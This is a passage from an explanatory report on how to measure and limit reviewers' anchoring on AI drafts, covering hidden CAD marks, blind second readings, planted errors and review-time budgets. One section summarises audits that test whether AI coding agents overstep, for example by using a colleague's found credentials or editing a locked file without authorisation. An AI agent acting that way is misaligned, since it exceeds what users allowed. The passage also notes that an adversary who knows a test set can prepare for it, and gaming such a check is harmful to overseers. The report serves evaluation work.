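Software can also keep its suggestions hidden until the reviewer asks for them. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) tested this with an artificial task modelled on breast screening. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, students looked for a "T" among shapes such as "L" in 384 images. Thirty students did the task with and without automatic marks. They were much less likely to find a target that the software had not marked, especially when only 10% of images contained one.

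Another 31 students did the same task but saw the software's assessment only after selecting a region. Unlike the earlier group, they did not miss more of the targets that the software had failed to detect. The software helped them slightly when targets were rare, but not when half of the images contained a target.

In this design, the software can confirm or cast doubt on a reviewer's suspicion, but it can't draw attention to a region the reviewer has passed over. This protects the reviewer's own search but rules out the help that was most useful in *WhoSaidIt*.

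In a separate experiment, Kunar let students choose whether to see the marks once they had given a first answer. They chose to see them on only 34% of images, and about as often when there was no tumour as when there was one, so they weren't saving the help for the cases that needed it. Misses were higher than with automatic marks (32% versus 26%), but false alarms were lower (17% versus 30%). *d′* was the same overall, so students who could choose were no better or worse at telling tumours from healthy tissue.

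Kunar suggests that the students in the study by Drew and colleagues may have used the help more because they earned points for good results. *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems* reports another experiment, with mock three-dimensional breast scans, in which people who had to activate the marks did not do detectably better than people without any. In the same experiment, automatic marks raised the hit rate by an average of 39% and saved about 17 seconds per scan.

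Letting people choose whether to open the AI's help is therefore a good way to keep their judgement independent, but it doesn't reliably improve that judgement. An organisation that uses this design should record when people open the help, so it can tell which answers they reached on their own.

### A second reader who doesn't see the verdict

The person who gives a first answer expects to see a draft. In a *blind second reading*, another person judges the same item independently.

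Lim and Neo (2026) used this method to check an automatic judge in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. Their audits test whether AI coding agents take actions the user hasn't authorised. One model takes over a real coding session, plays the user and steers the session towards a tempting situation. In the three scenarios described here, the agent finds a colleague's login details, needs to change a locked file, or gets questions from the user but no request for a change. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decides whether the agent overstepped.

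Lim and Neo had one person read 30 of 1,200 audits, ten for each scenario. The sample included clear positives, clear negatives and borderline cases. The reader had the judge's written criteria but didn't know its verdicts or which model was under test. The reader agreed with the judge on 25 cases, disagreed on three and couldn't decide two.

All three disagreements came from the scenario in which users only asked questions. The agent had edited only comments or documentation, and the reader didn't count this as overstepping. As worded, the criteria covered any edit, so Lim and Neo attributed the disagreements to the reader's mistake and kept the judge's verdicts. After weighting the sample to represent all 300 audits of this scenario, only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts matched the reader's. The reported share of sessions in which a model overstepped may therefore include many where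 it edited only comments or documentation. A reader who had seen "overstepped" beside each transcript might have accepted the verdict without raising the issue.

The sample is small. If the 28 cases had been a simple random sample, 25 agreements would give a 95% interval of about 72% to 98% for the agreement rate. For the other two scenarios, the reader agreed with the judge on all 18 decided cases. But if the true rate of disagreement in one scenario were 25%, ten random transcripts would still include no disagreements about 6% of the time. Lim and Neo also chose extra borderline cases, which makes the test harder but means 25 out of 28 doesn't estimate agreement across all the audits.

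Blind reading has the same main drawbacks as independent verification in survey coding. It takes extra labour and produces disagreements that someone has to settle. Settling them can bring the bias back, because a person who knows which answer came from the machine may favour either it or the colleague's. The fix is to show a third person both answers without their sources, as Berzak's team did when they compared analyses of learners' sentences. Even then, blind reading can't reveal errors that the machine and the reader both make.

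### Planted errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. The airport gets a record of how many of these artificial threats each screener catches, and screeners see threats far more often than they would in real luggage alone.

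A review team can do the same by putting known errors into drafts, a practice called *fault seeding*. Nobody has to work out the right answer afterwards, as they would with a blind second reading.

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the reviewer may be missing anywhere from one error in eight to more than half. The team would need around 80 planted errors to narrow the interval to about ten percentage points either side, and around 320 to narrow it to five. If one item in 100 is planted, 80 planted errors require 8,000 reviewed items. The team could plant errors more often, but the measured catch rate could then be higher than the rate in ordinary work because of the prevalence effect.

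Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real ones remain:

estimated real errors = real errors found / catch rate on planted errors.

If the reviewer found 35 real errors, the estimated total is 35/0.70 = 50, which means the reviewer missed an estimated 15. Given the interval for the catch rate, the number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 42.

All of this assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the reviewer catches real errors only half as often, they found 35% of them, and 65 remain instead of 15. In the emissions-table experiment by Beck's team, participants caught most wrong digits but missed most errors in applying the reporting rules. A team that planted wrong digits because they are easy to make would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors in applying rules. People may also learn what the planted errors look like. Kunar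 made all 100 tumours in each condition from four originals, which is fine for comparing displays but would be a poor test of a working radiologist.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to use the difference. The paper is about AI systems that write, defend and test software, and it defines a *coincident-failure ratio*:

reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors / reviewer's miss rate on errors planted independently of the model.

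If a reviewer misses 45% of the model's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 1.5. Ghanem takes a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the model tend to fail on the same items, and suggests calculating it separately for each type of error. But the ratio would also be above 1 if the planted errors were easier to spot. To tell these explanations apart, a team could have someone who hasn't seen the drafts look for the same errors. Ghanem's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

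The best planted errors are probably real ones. A team can collect mistakes that blind readers found in earlier drafts and put them back into the queue for reviewers who haven't seen them. This collection would lack any type of mistake that the blind readers also miss. Lim and Neo offer some evidence that a real starting point helps with records of what AI agents did. They had an AI judge compare transcripts with real coding sessions and choose the more realistic one. The judge chose transcripts that continued a real session 42% of the time, about as often as untouched real sessions (43%), but chose wholly invented scenarios only 29% of the time. Human reviewers might notice different clues than the AI judge did.

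Planting errors has risks too. Someone must remove every planted error before anyone uses the results, because a wrong dose left in a letter could seriously harm the patient. Ghanem warns that an adversary who learns which cases are in the test set could prepare for them, so the team should keep the set confidential and change it regularly.

### Warnings about anchoring

The easiest measure is to tell reviewers that the draft may influence them. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning with six analysts, who assigned topics to passages from school improvement plans in Missouri. The analysts worked without help, with a language model's suggestions, and with suggestions plus an instruction to be sceptical of them because of anchoring.

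| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts, corrected for chance | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the model by about 19 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by two points. With six analysts, that reduction could be noise. The analysts also worked fastest with the warning, although more careful checking would be expected to take longer. They all did the warning condition last, so practice may explain their speed.

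The paper also reports that no topic became significantly more or less common with suggestions, and concludes in one place that the analysts were not relying too much on the suggestions. This doesn't follow, because analysts can use a topic just as often but attach it to different passages, and with only 12 plans the test could have missed a sizeable change. But the higher agreement alone doesn't prove harm either.

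A blunter warning can be more effective. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild statement about the software's drawbacks had no effect on people searching mammograms. When the researchers described the drawbacks strongly and told people not to use the marks, people made fewer mistakes on wrongly marked images without missing more of the correctly marked tumours. Wrong marks still influenced them, though less. If an organisation would have to tell its reviewers to ignore the drafts, it should also consider hiding them.

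Warnings also failed to solve the problem in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment and in the research on biased writing assistants. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave it out, but it can't replace a judgement that someone makes without seeing the draft.

### Dividing 1,000 review hours

A team that wants to finish its reviews and also measure its errors has to divide its time between the two. Suppose a filter screens 200,000 AI answers in a month and flags 13,000, and the team has 1,000 hours for review. It could use 650 hours for assisted review of every flagged answer, 200 for blind second readings of a random sample of those answers, and 150 for reviewing a random sample of the unflagged ones.

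The example assumes that people review ten answers an hour without a draft and 20 with one. Unflagged answers are an exception: people read 20 of them an hour even without a draft, because most are plainly harmless. Assisted and blind reviewers disagree on a fifth of the answers they both read. A third person settles six disagreements an hour, always correctly. The example also assumes that every case assisted reviewers confirm is real. The numbers of cases below are invented.

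| Use of time | Hours | Answers read | True cases found | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted review of flagged answers | 650 | 13,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Blind reading of flagged answers, with time to settle disagreements | 200 | 1,500 | 45 that assisted review missed | 390 |
| Random unflagged answers | 150 | 3,000 | 6 | 374 |

Assisted review is the most useful part of the design, and it measures what share of the queue is true cases. The blind readings measure what assisted reviewers missed. Each of the 45 cases represents 8.7 flagged answers, which gives an estimate of 390 missed cases, with a 95% interval from about 280 to 520. The unflagged sample measures what the filter missed. Each of its six cases represents about 62 answers, so the interval is much wider, from about 140 to 810.

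The three parts add up to an estimated 4,264 true cases. The filter caught 91% of them and assisted reviewers recognised 90% of those, so the pipeline's recall is about 82%. If only the number of unflagged cases varies across its interval, recall ranges from 74% to 87%.

The true recall is probably lower than 82%. If an assisted reviewer and a blind reader both dismiss a true case, they don't disagree, so nobody counts it. Readers of the unflagged sample will also overlook some cases. If they miss a fifth, the estimate of 374 should be about 470. Planting 80 errors among the flagged answers would take only four more hours and would give a separate, rough check on the assisted reviewers.

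Taking these measurements leaves less time for finding cases. The team spent 350 hours outside assisted review and found only 51 cases directly. In that time, it could have reviewed the 7,000 highest-scoring unflagged answers using AI drafts. If those answers contained 250 of the missed cases and reviewers recognised 90% of them, the team would have found 225. That would have done more good this month but left the team with no estimate of how many cases it was still missing. A team whose filter and models often change has more reason to spend time on the measurements than one that checked the same system last month.

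Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample. Moving 50 hours there from the blind readings would lower the standard error of the total number of missed cases from about 163 to about 148. Sampling more heavily just below the filter's threshold could lower it further without adding hours.
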